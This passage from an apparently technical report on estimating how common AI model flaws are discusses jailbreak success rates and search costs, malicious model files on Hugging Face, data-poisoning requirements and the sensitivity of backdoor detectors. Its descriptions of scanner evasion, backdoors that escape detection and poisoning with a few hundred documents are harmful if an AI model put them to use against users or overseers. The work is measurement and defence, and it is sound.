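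Under steady growth, the true stock always lies between the two wrong answers. For flaws that last exactly x months, the stock is the total introduced over the past x months. Multiplying this month's introductions by x overestimates that total, because the rate of introduction is now at its highest. Multiplying this month's discoveries by x underestimates it, because the flaws discovered this month were introduced x months ago, when the rate was lowest. This is true for every x, so it is also true for any mixture of durations. If deployments are shrinking, the two bounds change places.

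The error grows with the duration. These figures keep the six-month doubling time, the exponential distribution and 100 new flawed deployments this month:

| True mean duration | Real stock | Introductions × true mean | Discoveries × observed mean | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 100 | 80 | 0.9 months |
| 6 months | 354 | 600 | 209 | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 636 | 2,400 | 169 | 6.4 months |
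| 4 years | 733 | 4,800 | 112 | 7.3 months |

For flaws that last a month, growth matters less than the other uncertainties. For flaws as durable as those in open-source code, the two methods differ by a factor of more than 40. The last column shows why a short record can't establish how long flaws last. With this rate of growth, the mean age of discovered flaws can't exceed 8.7 months, however long flaws last, so an observed average of seven months is compatible with a true mean of either three years or four.

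## Jailbreaks and the assumption that flaws are rare

The shortcut P ≈ I × D works only when few copies are flawed, which is probably not true for jailbreaks. Testers have found a way around the safeguards of almost every model they have attacked seriously, though some models released in 2026 have resisted attacks for much longer than earlier ones.

### How often testers succeed

A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report does not give the number of systems tested. The institute had studied more than 30, but it may have tested the safeguards of only some.

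The number of systems tested matters because a perfect record from a small sample is weak evidence. If the institute tested ten systems and only 74% of all systems had a findable universal jailbreak, it would still have had about a 5% chance of finding one in all ten. With thirty systems, it would have had about the same chance of a perfect record if 90% of all systems had one. The sample was also not random, since it consisted mostly of leading models, whose developers probably spend more on safeguards than most.

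The institute also compared two systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Both tests covered biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most other areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much safer by default, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

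The institute kept finding jailbreaks in 2026. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute took six hours that spring to find a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the risks and tests of its next model, GPT-5.6, in a document called a system card. Penligent, a security company that summarised the card, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

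Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is the main exception. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. Bansal's blog post, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, adds that an outside bug bounty of over 1,000 hours also found none. These figures come from the developer or a summary of its launch, and do not show how skilled the testers were or how long each one worked.

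An independent comparison from July supports the same conclusion. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreak candidates and 500 assembled by experts, and called a candidate universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random candidates and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal candidates for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

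Working jailbreaks could exist even though none of the 1,000 candidates succeeded. If 0.3% of all candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues estimate that their components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working variants. They also left out the more powerful and expensive kinds of attack. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, although the UK institute had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI had updated those safeguards between the two tests.

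### What happens to the formula

If nearly every model version has at least one undiscovered jailbreak, the shortcut fails, and the odds formula gives a prevalence of 99.0% when I × D is 100 and 99.9% when it is 1,000. A tenfold error in the introduction rate or the duration would therefore barely change the estimate, and the estimate would not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

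The release formula, P = q × D / L, gives the same result. If every version ships with jailbreaks, q is 1. A version can have many jailbreaks, so D lasts until the developer knows about all of them, which usually will not happen before the version is retired. D then equals L, and P is 100%. For example, if a version ships with 1,000 jailbreaks and testers find 99% of them during its working life, about ten are still undiscovered at the end, so the version counts as flawed throughout despite the testers' useful work.

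Counting jailbreaks instead of flawed versions does not help much. If the 1,000 random candidates were typical of the whole pool, more than six million variants would work on Grok 4.5, nearly all of them recombinations of the same 67 components. Adding a component would raise that number and merging two would lower it, without any change to the model.

### Setting a bar

The share of flawed versions becomes informative again if the estimate counts only jailbreaks that meet a stated threshold. The threshold must specify at least how many kinds of harmful request the jailbreak unlocks, how often it succeeds, and how much skill a person needs to find and use it.

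Claude Fable 5 shows how much depends on this choice. On 12 June 2026, three days after its release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

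A narrow jailbreak was therefore the reason for the suspension. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. It considers the behaviour borderline because it had set its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also disputed another claimed jailbreak from the days after launch.

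Fable 5 counts as flawed at release if any successful bypass qualifies, but nobody had publicly shown a universal jailbreak for it by the end of June. Across the four models that Timm and colleagues tested, counting only universal jailbreaks instead of any bypass could lower the flawed share from 100% to 50%. The result also depends on the subject of the requests. Ten of the expert-made candidates were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

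Developers are now trying to agree on a scale for grading jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks with five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a version with four similar scores, each from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

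These scales are meant for deciding which reports are urgent, and one feature makes them hard to use for counting flaws. They measure the attacker's gain against other tools available at the time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been rated severe just before then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A survey repeated each year on this scale could therefore show fewer flawed models even if no model had changed. An estimator could avoid this by always comparing against the tools available on one fixed date.

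The second problem is that a jailbreak's score rises when it becomes public. A jailbreak that only a trusted researcher knows gets the lowest score for how easy it is to obtain, and one that nobody has found has no clear score on that measure. For undiscovered jailbreaks, the estimator would do better to leave out that score and measure how long people take to find one.

With a strict enough bar, few versions are flawed and the release formula becomes useful again. But q, the share of versions that ship with a jailbreak above the bar, is hard to establish. A version passes only if testers searched and found nothing, and a longer search might have found something.

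### Measuring the search

A more direct measure is the chance that a search of a given length succeeds. Let T be the mean time a particular kind of tester needs to find a jailbreak above the bar. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the chance of finding none in h hours is exp(−h/T), so

chance of finding at least one = 1 − exp(−h/T)

If the average time to find a jailbreak, T, is 10 hours, a 20-hour search has a 1 − exp(−2), or 86%, chance of finding one. This probability is useful even when every version is flawed. A version with a T of 10 minutes and one with a T of 1,000 hours both have jailbreaks, but a 20-hour search will almost certainly break the first and has only a 2% chance of breaking the second.

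The UK institute's times each come from a single search, so they give only a rough idea of T. Under the constant-rate assumption, one search that succeeds after seven hours is compatible with a T from about 2 to 280 hours, at 95% confidence. The evidence that the second system was harder to break is stronger than that range suggests. If both systems had the same T, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about 1 in 43 pairs of searches. But the institute may have chosen this pair because it showed a large difference, which would weaken the evidence.

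Unsuccessful searches give a lower limit on T. If testers search for H hours and find nothing, T is probably at least H/3, because if T were shorter, they would have found a flaw more than 95% of the time. The 1,000-hour bounty on Fable 5 would put T above about 330 hours for a universal jailbreak, so a 20-hour search would have at most a 6% chance of finding one. This treats all hours as equal, although a hundred casual participants working ten hours each are probably less effective than five experts working 200 hours each.

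Timm and colleagues measured effort in money rather than hours, and the formula works the same way with dollars. The last column applies it to their average costs for a random search:

| Model | Average cost of finding one universal jailbreak | Chance that $100 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000 | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000 | under 1% |

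The two figures over $14,000 are statistical lower limits, since the researchers found nothing. For cyberattacks alone, the figure for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement cautions that these amounts are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and are not market prices.

A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for this kind of search, because each random candidate has the same chance of working as the last. It is a poor assumption for people. Someone who has to develop a new method is unlikely to succeed in the first five minutes, so the chance of early success is lower than the formula predicts. Testers also learn. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the candidates that experts put together were universal, compared with under 2% of the random ones. The rate may also fall over time, because testers may try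 their best ideas first and then run out, as Lohn and Jackson found in bug bounties, and a developer may strengthen the filters during the search.

Averaging over different models also breaks the formula. Suppose half of all versions can be broken by a known method with a T of 10 minutes, and the other half have a T of 100 hours. The average T is about 50 hours, so the formula gives a 20-hour search a 33% chance of success. The search would actually break nearly all of the first half and 18% of the second, for an overall chance of 59%. At 200 hours the formula is too high instead, giving 98% when the true figure is 93%. A developer or institute could avoid all these problems by publishing the share of searches that had succeeded after 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours, counting unsuccessful searches in the total.

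T also depends on the tester. The UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one its experts developed in seven hours. Cheap automated searches may still rank models correctly. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert-made candidate jailbreaks had their highest success rates on nearly the same combinations of model and subject, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the two weaker models. Experts found many more jailbreaks, but mostly for combinations where random search had already found some.

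### Whether developers can patch a jailbreak

Software developers usually fix a flaw by changing the faulty lines of code. How long jailbreaks last and whether T rises after a fix depend partly on whether AI models can be fixed in a similar way.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security experts, lawyers and officials, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) argued that removing a flaw from a model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or be impossible. They expected developers to leave models with known flaws online and concentrate on limiting the damage. Bieringer and colleagues add that AI weaknesses are generally not specific to one model, so the same kind of attack may work on many developers' products. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible"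 and that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

Developers do close particular jailbreaks, often without changing the model's weights. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and said that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company said, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The fix took at most 18 days, counted from the export controls to the announcement, but the product was offline and the government was involved, so it is probably a poor guide to routine repairs. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported in GPT-5.6 and put countermeasures in place before release.

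Anthropic's repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. After OpenAI updated the safeguards of GPT-5.5, the UK institute could not verify the final version, so the public has only OpenAI's claim that the fix worked. For GPT-5.6, the institute expected that further testing would uncover similar jailbreak methods.

How much a repair helps depends on how many other jailbreaks remain. Suppose a model has N jailbreaks, and testers would find each one independently after 1,000 hours of searching if it were the only one.

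The two Ns cancel, so each jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and T for the whole model is 1,000 / N. With ten jailbreaks, T is 100 hours, and closing one raises it to 111. With 1,000 jailbreaks, T is one hour, and closing one adds about four seconds. In the second case, a developer who fixes only the reported jailbreaks would barely change T, even after fixing dozens.

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests that some developers do better than this and close whole groups of jailbreaks at once. The UK institute attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards, including training and real-time monitoring, and to faster repair of reported jailbreaks. So the workshop's claim seems right about eliminating jailbreaks as a class but too pessimistic about making them hard to find, at least for hosted models.

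It fits open-weight models much better, since the developer cannot change copies that other people hold. The institute points out that those people can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters. Davies estimated that such models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The number of undiscovered jailbreaks matters less for an open-weight copy than for a hosted model, because the known ones still work on the copy.

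## Backdoors and malicious model files: counting rare flaws with imperfect tests

Almost every model version has a jailbreak, so counting the flawed versions is not very informative. Malicious model files are rare enough for a count to be useful, but an estimate requires finding a few bad files among many thousands and knowing how many the search missed. Backdoors may also be rare, and they are much harder to test for.

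Most flaws count as discovered when the developer learns of them. This definition does not work for malicious files, because the person who uploaded the file usually wrote the harmful code. The platform hosting the file is the party that can act, so a malicious file counts as undiscovered until the platform learns that it is malicious.

### Three files in ten thousand

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share more than two million models, and recorded the operations each file requested from the operating system. Loading a model follows a predictable routine, so they had compiled a list of permitted actions from about 1,600 models and checked each entry by hand. They flagged any file that did something not on the list, such as running operating-system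 commands. They inspected the 23 flagged files and confirmed that all were malicious, a rate of 2.9 in 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate in the population they sampled could be between about 1.9 and 4.4 in 10,000.

Applying this rate to every model on the site would give about 600 malicious ones, but the sample does not represent the whole site. The researchers chose only repositories (the folders in which people publish models) that had been updated in 2025 and matched the names of two programming frameworks, Keras and PyTorch. From these they took only five file types, all of which can carry executable code. Formats such as SafeTensors hold only weights, so the rate among them should be far lower.

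In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined model-loading methods advertised as secure by their makers. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per file or per repository. The 2026 study started from 40,162 repositories containing 88,789 files. If the 23 malicious files came from 23 different repositories, nearly 6 in 10,000 repositories were malicious, about twice the rate for files.

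The scan could also miss malicious files in several ways:

- The researchers dropped 10,815 files because the programs those files needed were not installed. If malicious code were ten times as common among them, the overall rate would be about 6 in 10,000.
- They only loaded the files and did not run the models on any input, though some harmful code acts only when the model is used.
- They tested on Linux, so code written for Windows would probably have failed to run.
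- They took no measures against files that detect monitoring and behave well while it lasts, although they knew of no such model files in circulation.

Some harmful code is in the loading code that comes with a model, which a scan of model files does not cover. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found that 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) include their own loading code, which runs if the user agrees to trust it.

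### Comparing the scans

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a similar tool, ModelShield, which also runs each model on made-up input. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious models, 19 of which acted only after loading. A scan like the one by Digregorio and colleagues would therefore have missed nearly half. If the same split held for the earlier sample, the true rate in that sample would be about 5.5 in 10,000.

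Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August. They also cite a 2024 study that used MalHug, a tool that searches the code in model files for suspicious patterns without running it.

| Scan of Hugging Face | Scanned | Malicious | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | over 705,000 | 91 | 1.3 |
| Digregorio and colleagues' scan, files from repositories updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 2.9 |
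| ModelShield, spring 2026 uploads | 105,000 | 41 | 3.9 |
| ModelShield, extended scan | 224,164 | 105 | 4.7 |

The rising rate is weak evidence of a growing threat, because the tools, file types and definitions differ. The definition of "malicious" alone can change a count by a quarter. Both teams tested their tools on a published collection of harmless and malicious files. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled 21 of its 80 usable malicious files as harmless, mostly because the code only printed a message. Under the original labels, their tool would have missed 26% of the malicious files instead of none.

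Most of the 41 models that Ali and Case found look like security researchers' tests of the scanners. Of the 41, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and three accounts uploaded 19. Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real malware, and two more of the 105 in the extended scan. That makes four in about 329,000 models, or roughly 1 in 80,000. This lower rate is suited to estimating the number of attacks, and the higher rate to estimating the number of files that can run unwanted code. Names are not conclusive evidence of motive, since one of the real malware samples had "test" in its name.

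### How many the scan missed

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed models that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean models that it passes. To check ModelShield's sensitivity, Ali and Case ran several other scanners, which read a file without running it, on 10,000 of the models. Together these scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Two of the other three crashed before their harmful code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

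Five out of eight is a sensitivity of 63%, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 24% and 92%. Dividing the 41 detections by 63% gives about 66 malicious models, or 6.2 in 10,000, and the sensitivity range gives 4.3 to 16 in 10,000. None of these figures include models that every tool missed.

The correction also suggests that the scan missed about 25 malicious models. These are more relevant than the 41 to an estimate of undiscovered flaws, because the 41 were no longer undiscovered once the scan had found them and somebody had reported them.

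### How long malicious files stay online

One of the two malware samples from the spring scan gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it. According to Ali and Case, Hugging Face removed it within two days, but one reported model is not enough to estimate an average removal time. Of the 41 models, 29 were still online in September 2026, at least four months after upload.

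By Little's law, the average number of models online equals the arrival rate times the average time each stays online. The 41 models arrived over six weeks, or about one a day. If each lasted two days, about two would be online at any time. If 29 of the 41 lasted at least four months, the mean duration would be at least 84 days, and more than 80 would be online at any time.

Hugging Face's own scanner had already flagged six of the 41 in full and one in part when Ali and Case scanned them, so not all of them were undiscovered. All six were still online in September, whereas the scanner had passed all twelve of the models that had disappeared. Nine of the twelve came from a single account, whose owner may have deleted them. Whether the platform has flagged a file is therefore a poor guide to when the file will disappear, so an estimator needs separate figures for how long files stay undiscovered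 and how long they stay online.

### Why these scans cannot find backdoors

All of these tools look for code that harms the computer running the model. A backdoor in the weights is a pattern in numbers, so the computer loads the same kind of file and does the same kind of arithmetic as for a clean model, and only the output differs. Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions, such as poisoning. Their test has essentially zero sensitivity to backdoors, so the 77,951 files without malicious code could still contain backdoors. A backdoored model stored in a weights-only format would correctly pass every scan for harmful code.

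### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Estimating the number of backdoors from the introduction rate requires knowing how often attackers succeed in planting them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how difficult this is by training language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although the training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

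Souly and colleagues' result means that a larger training dataset does not protect a model from this attack, at least up to 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for further training of an existing model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, an attack that needed 250 documents for the smallest dataset would have needed about 10,800 for the largest.

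However, the experiment measures how much an attack requires, not how often anyone attempts one or how often developers filter out the poisoned documents, so it doesn't show how often backdoors are introduced. It does suggest that new backdoors might appear in clusters, because several developers may train on the same poisoned source.

### What backdoor detectors have achieved

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models. The scanner looks for signs that a trigger leaves in a model's internal behaviour and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. One step generates text from the model without a prompt, in the hope that memorised fragments of the poisoned training data will appear. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a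 backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with how it changed the weights of clean models. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks small add-ons that adapt image generators by testing every word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible trigger.

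| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 | Language models |
| Weight-change detector | All, in a run with 50 suspects | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction | Small language models |
| TokenScanner | 96.6% | 11% | Add-ons for image generators |

The Hacker News (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that its scanner has a low false-positive rate, but the test included only 13 clean models. The scanner flagged none of them, yet a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time, so its specificity could be as low as about 80%. Its sensitivity is better established, at roughly 74% to 95% for backdoors like those in the test.

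The weight-change detector shows how specificity can fail outside the laboratory. Its two false alarms were both on clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The original false-positive rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but real developers use many recipes, and six models are too few to show that the correction works for all of them.

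Other detectors monitor a model while it runs. In controlled experiments, they almost perfectly distinguished moments when a backdoor was about to act from ordinary ones. They could protect users, but they would not help in a survey of models, because the surveyors would not know which input triggers the backdoor.

It is an open question whether an adversary has planted a weight backdoor in any widely used model. These experiments cannot settle it because researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Confirming a case would require finding a trigger, showing that the model's behaviour changes sharply when the trigger is present, and ruling out an accident of training. Estimating a rate from confirmed cases would also require knowing how many models people had examined and how thoroughly.

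### When a survey finds nothing

Suppose a survey tests n randomly chosen models and finds no backdoor. If a share P of all models were backdoored and the test never missed one, the chance of this result would be (1 − P)^n, or approximately exp(−nP) when P is small. The chance falls to 5% when nP is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the share is therefore

P ≤ 3 / n

With 300 clean results, at most about 1% of models are backdoored. The same reasoning gave the lower limit of H/3 hours on the time needed to find a jailbreak when H hours of searching had found none.

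An imperfect test weakens the bound. If its sensitivity is s, each model has a chance of only P × s of being flagged, so

P ≤ 3 / (n × s)

If a test with 50% sensitivity detects no backdoors in 300 models, the upper bound on the share of backdoored models is 2%. The surveyors would need to test 60,000 models with no detections to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are backdoored.

Ali and Case's malicious-file scans found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other sharing platforms. For the two together, the upper bound on the rate of malicious models is 0.75 in 10,000 if the test is perfect and 1.2 in 10,000 if its sensitivity is 63%. At Hugging Face's detection rate, the scans would have found about 16, so chance does not explain the difference. The reason may only be that researchers who test scanners prefer to upload their files to Hugging Face. For Kaggle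 alone, the bound at 63% sensitivity is 4.8 in 10,000, which is higher than the rate ModelShield detected on Hugging Face, so the 10,000 clean results are weak evidence that Kaggle is safer.

The bound also assumes a random sample of independent models. A hundred models derived from the same ancestor may all have inherited its backdoor, or may all lack one, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred independent models. We would also learn little about obscure models from a sample of the best-known ones.

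### Why most alarms are false

When a flaw is rare, most of the models that even a good test flags are clean. Suppose a survey tests 100,000 models, of which 0.1% are backdoored, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or 8%, are backdoored. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only to 9%, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase it to 47%.

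The scanners that Ali and Case compared with ModelShield did worse in practice. Only 8 of the 565 models they flagged (1.4%) were malicious, and they wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. Treating every flagged model as malicious would have overstated prevalence about seventyfold.

### Correcting the flagged share

The flagged share of a sample consists of flawed models that the test caught and clean models that it flagged by mistake:

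flagged share = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for P gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease surveys:

P = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented survey, the flagged share is 1.089%, so P is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the specificity. If the surveyors see the same 1,089 flags and assume a slightly different specificity, they get very different results:

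| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | below zero |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can double the estimate or make it negative. Measuring a specificity of 99% that precisely would take about 38,000 models known to be clean, and Microsoft's test had 13. The specificity of its scanner could be as low as 80%, in which case it could flag a fifth of the models in a survey even if none had a backdoor.

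Finding models known to be clean is also difficult. Researchers can be confident that a model is clean if they trained it themselves on data they control, but such models are mostly small and built in similar ways. If they use popular downloaded models instead, they have to assume those models are clean, which is what the survey is meant to find out.

Manual confirmation avoids most of this difficulty. If people inspect every flagged model and discard the false alarms, specificity is effectively 100%, and the corrected estimate is the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. This is why the estimate of 6.2 malicious models in 10,000 needed no figure for false alarms. An analyst can confirm that a file is malicious by reading its code or watching what it does. The closest equivalent for a backdoor is recovering a trigger that demonstrably works, which is harder than detecting that some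 backdoor exists. Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six test models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. A survey that counts only models with recovered triggers therefore has few false alarms but lower sensitivity, and it should divide the confirmed share by that lower sensitivity.

### Sensitivity and duration look alike

Even after a perfect correction for false alarms, flaws that the test misses can distort an estimate of how long flaws last. The same problem arises when doctors estimate how long a cancer is detectable by screening before it causes symptoms. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* (Geurts, Aarts and colleagues, 2022) reviews 34 methods for estimating this period. The simplest divides the prevalence found at screening by the incidence of the disease, which is the steady-state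 formula rearranged. It assumes that the test finds every cancer, unless the analyst also divides by the test's sensitivity.

The reviewers note that a high detection rate can come from either a sensitive test or a long detectable phase. In data from one French bowel-cancer programme, one method gave a detectable phase of two years and a sensitivity of 75%, while others gave about five years and 50%.

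The same ambiguity would affect backdoors. Suppose 1% of deployed copies acquire a backdoor each year, and a survey confirms backdoors in 0.5%. The backdoors might last six months and the test might catch all of them, in which case the true prevalence is 0.5%. Or they might last a year and the test might catch half, in which case it is 1%. The survey cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Known flaws and an adversary's flaws

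So far, sensitivity has been a fixed property of a test. It also depends on which flaws the test faces, and attackers choose theirs. Malicious model files provide the best evidence, because researchers have measured the same scanners on an older collection of 84 malicious files and on the 41 models from spring 2026:

| Scanner | Older collection | Spring 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 29% |
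| PickleScan | 94% | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 93% |

Judging by the models' names, many of the new uploaders were trying to get past these particular scanners. Applying ModelScan's 89% from the older collection to the 2026 uploads would have understated the number of malicious models by a factor of three. The comparison slightly understates the scanners' performance, because it leaves out malicious models that they caught and ModelShield missed.

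Even on the same files, sensitivity can depend on how people run the tool. Digregorio and colleagues report that the scanner Fickling detected every malicious file in the collection. Ali and Case, using a later version, report that it detected only 2 of 84 because it could not read some file types. A published sensitivity therefore applies only to the version and settings that produced it.

The backdoor detectors' own results hint at a similar gap. TokenScanner's 96.6% is an average over seven kinds of attack, and the figure for one kind is 80%. An attacker who knew this would use that kind, so 80% is a better guide than the average. The weight-change detector separated backdoored models from clean ones by a wide margin on the model its makers developed it with, but by much narrower margins on two others.

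A larger change in the type of backdoor can undermine a method's basic premise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a certain tone and subject instead of a fixed phrase. Of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The experiment did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that the 88% may not apply to backdoors without a fixed trigger.

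If auditors measured a detector's sensitivity on real backdoors it had found, it would score well because the test would leave out the ones it missed. A fairer test would have people outside the detector's team plant flaws without telling the team what kind they had chosen.

Suppose a survey of 3,000 models with Microsoft's scanner found no backdoors. With a sensitivity of 88%, the upper bound on prevalence would be 0.11%. If the scanner caught only 10% of the backdoors that real attackers plant, the bound would be 1%, and if it caught none, the survey would set no bound. The surveyors could still conclude that at most 0.11% of the models have a backdoor of the kind used to test the scanner.

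## From flawed versions to flawed copies

Surveys like these estimate the share of model versions that have a flaw. Multiplying that share by the number of running copies gives the average number of flawed copies. If 5% of versions have a backdoor and a million copies are running, the average is 50,000. The true number may be far from that, because copies of the same version are not independent cases.

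### Copies that share weights

All copies of a version run on the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights is in every copy. Harmful code in a model file is also in every copy if operators copy the file unchanged. However, an operator's filters or settings can keep users from reaching the flaw in some copies.

Suppose that 20 versions are in use, each with 50,000 copies, and that each version has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, independently of the others. The number of flawed copies is then a multiple of 50,000. The expected number is 50,000, but the chance that all 20 versions are clean is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The standard deviation is 0.97 versions (the square root of 20 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 49,000 copies.

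If each copy independently had a 5% chance of being flawed, the standard deviation would be the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 220 copies, and the number of flawed copies would almost always lie between 49,300 and 50,700. An analyst who assumed this would publish a narrow range that missed the true number 62% of the time.

Real versions also differ in popularity. Suppose one version has 600,000 copies and the other 19 share the remaining 400,000, about 21,000 each. The expected number of flawed copies is still 50,000 and the chance of having none is still 36%, but the standard deviation rises to about 132,000.

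| Flawed copies | Even spread | One version with 60% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 1 to 50,000 | 38% | 53% |
| 50,001 to 200,000 | 26% | 6% |
| More than 200,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

In the uneven case, 30,000 of the expected 50,000 flawed copies come from the 5% chance that the leading version is flawed. The true number is below 50,000 about 89% of the time, but at least 600,000 if the leading version is flawed. The expected number alone does not show this spread, so an estimator should publish the distribution, or at least the chances of zero and of a very large number.

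In general, the standard deviation of the flawed share is the square root of p × (1 − p) × S, where p is the chance that a version is flawed and S is the sum of the squares of each version's share of the copies. Dividing 1 by S gives an effective number of independent versions, which is 20 in the even case and 2.7 in the uneven one.

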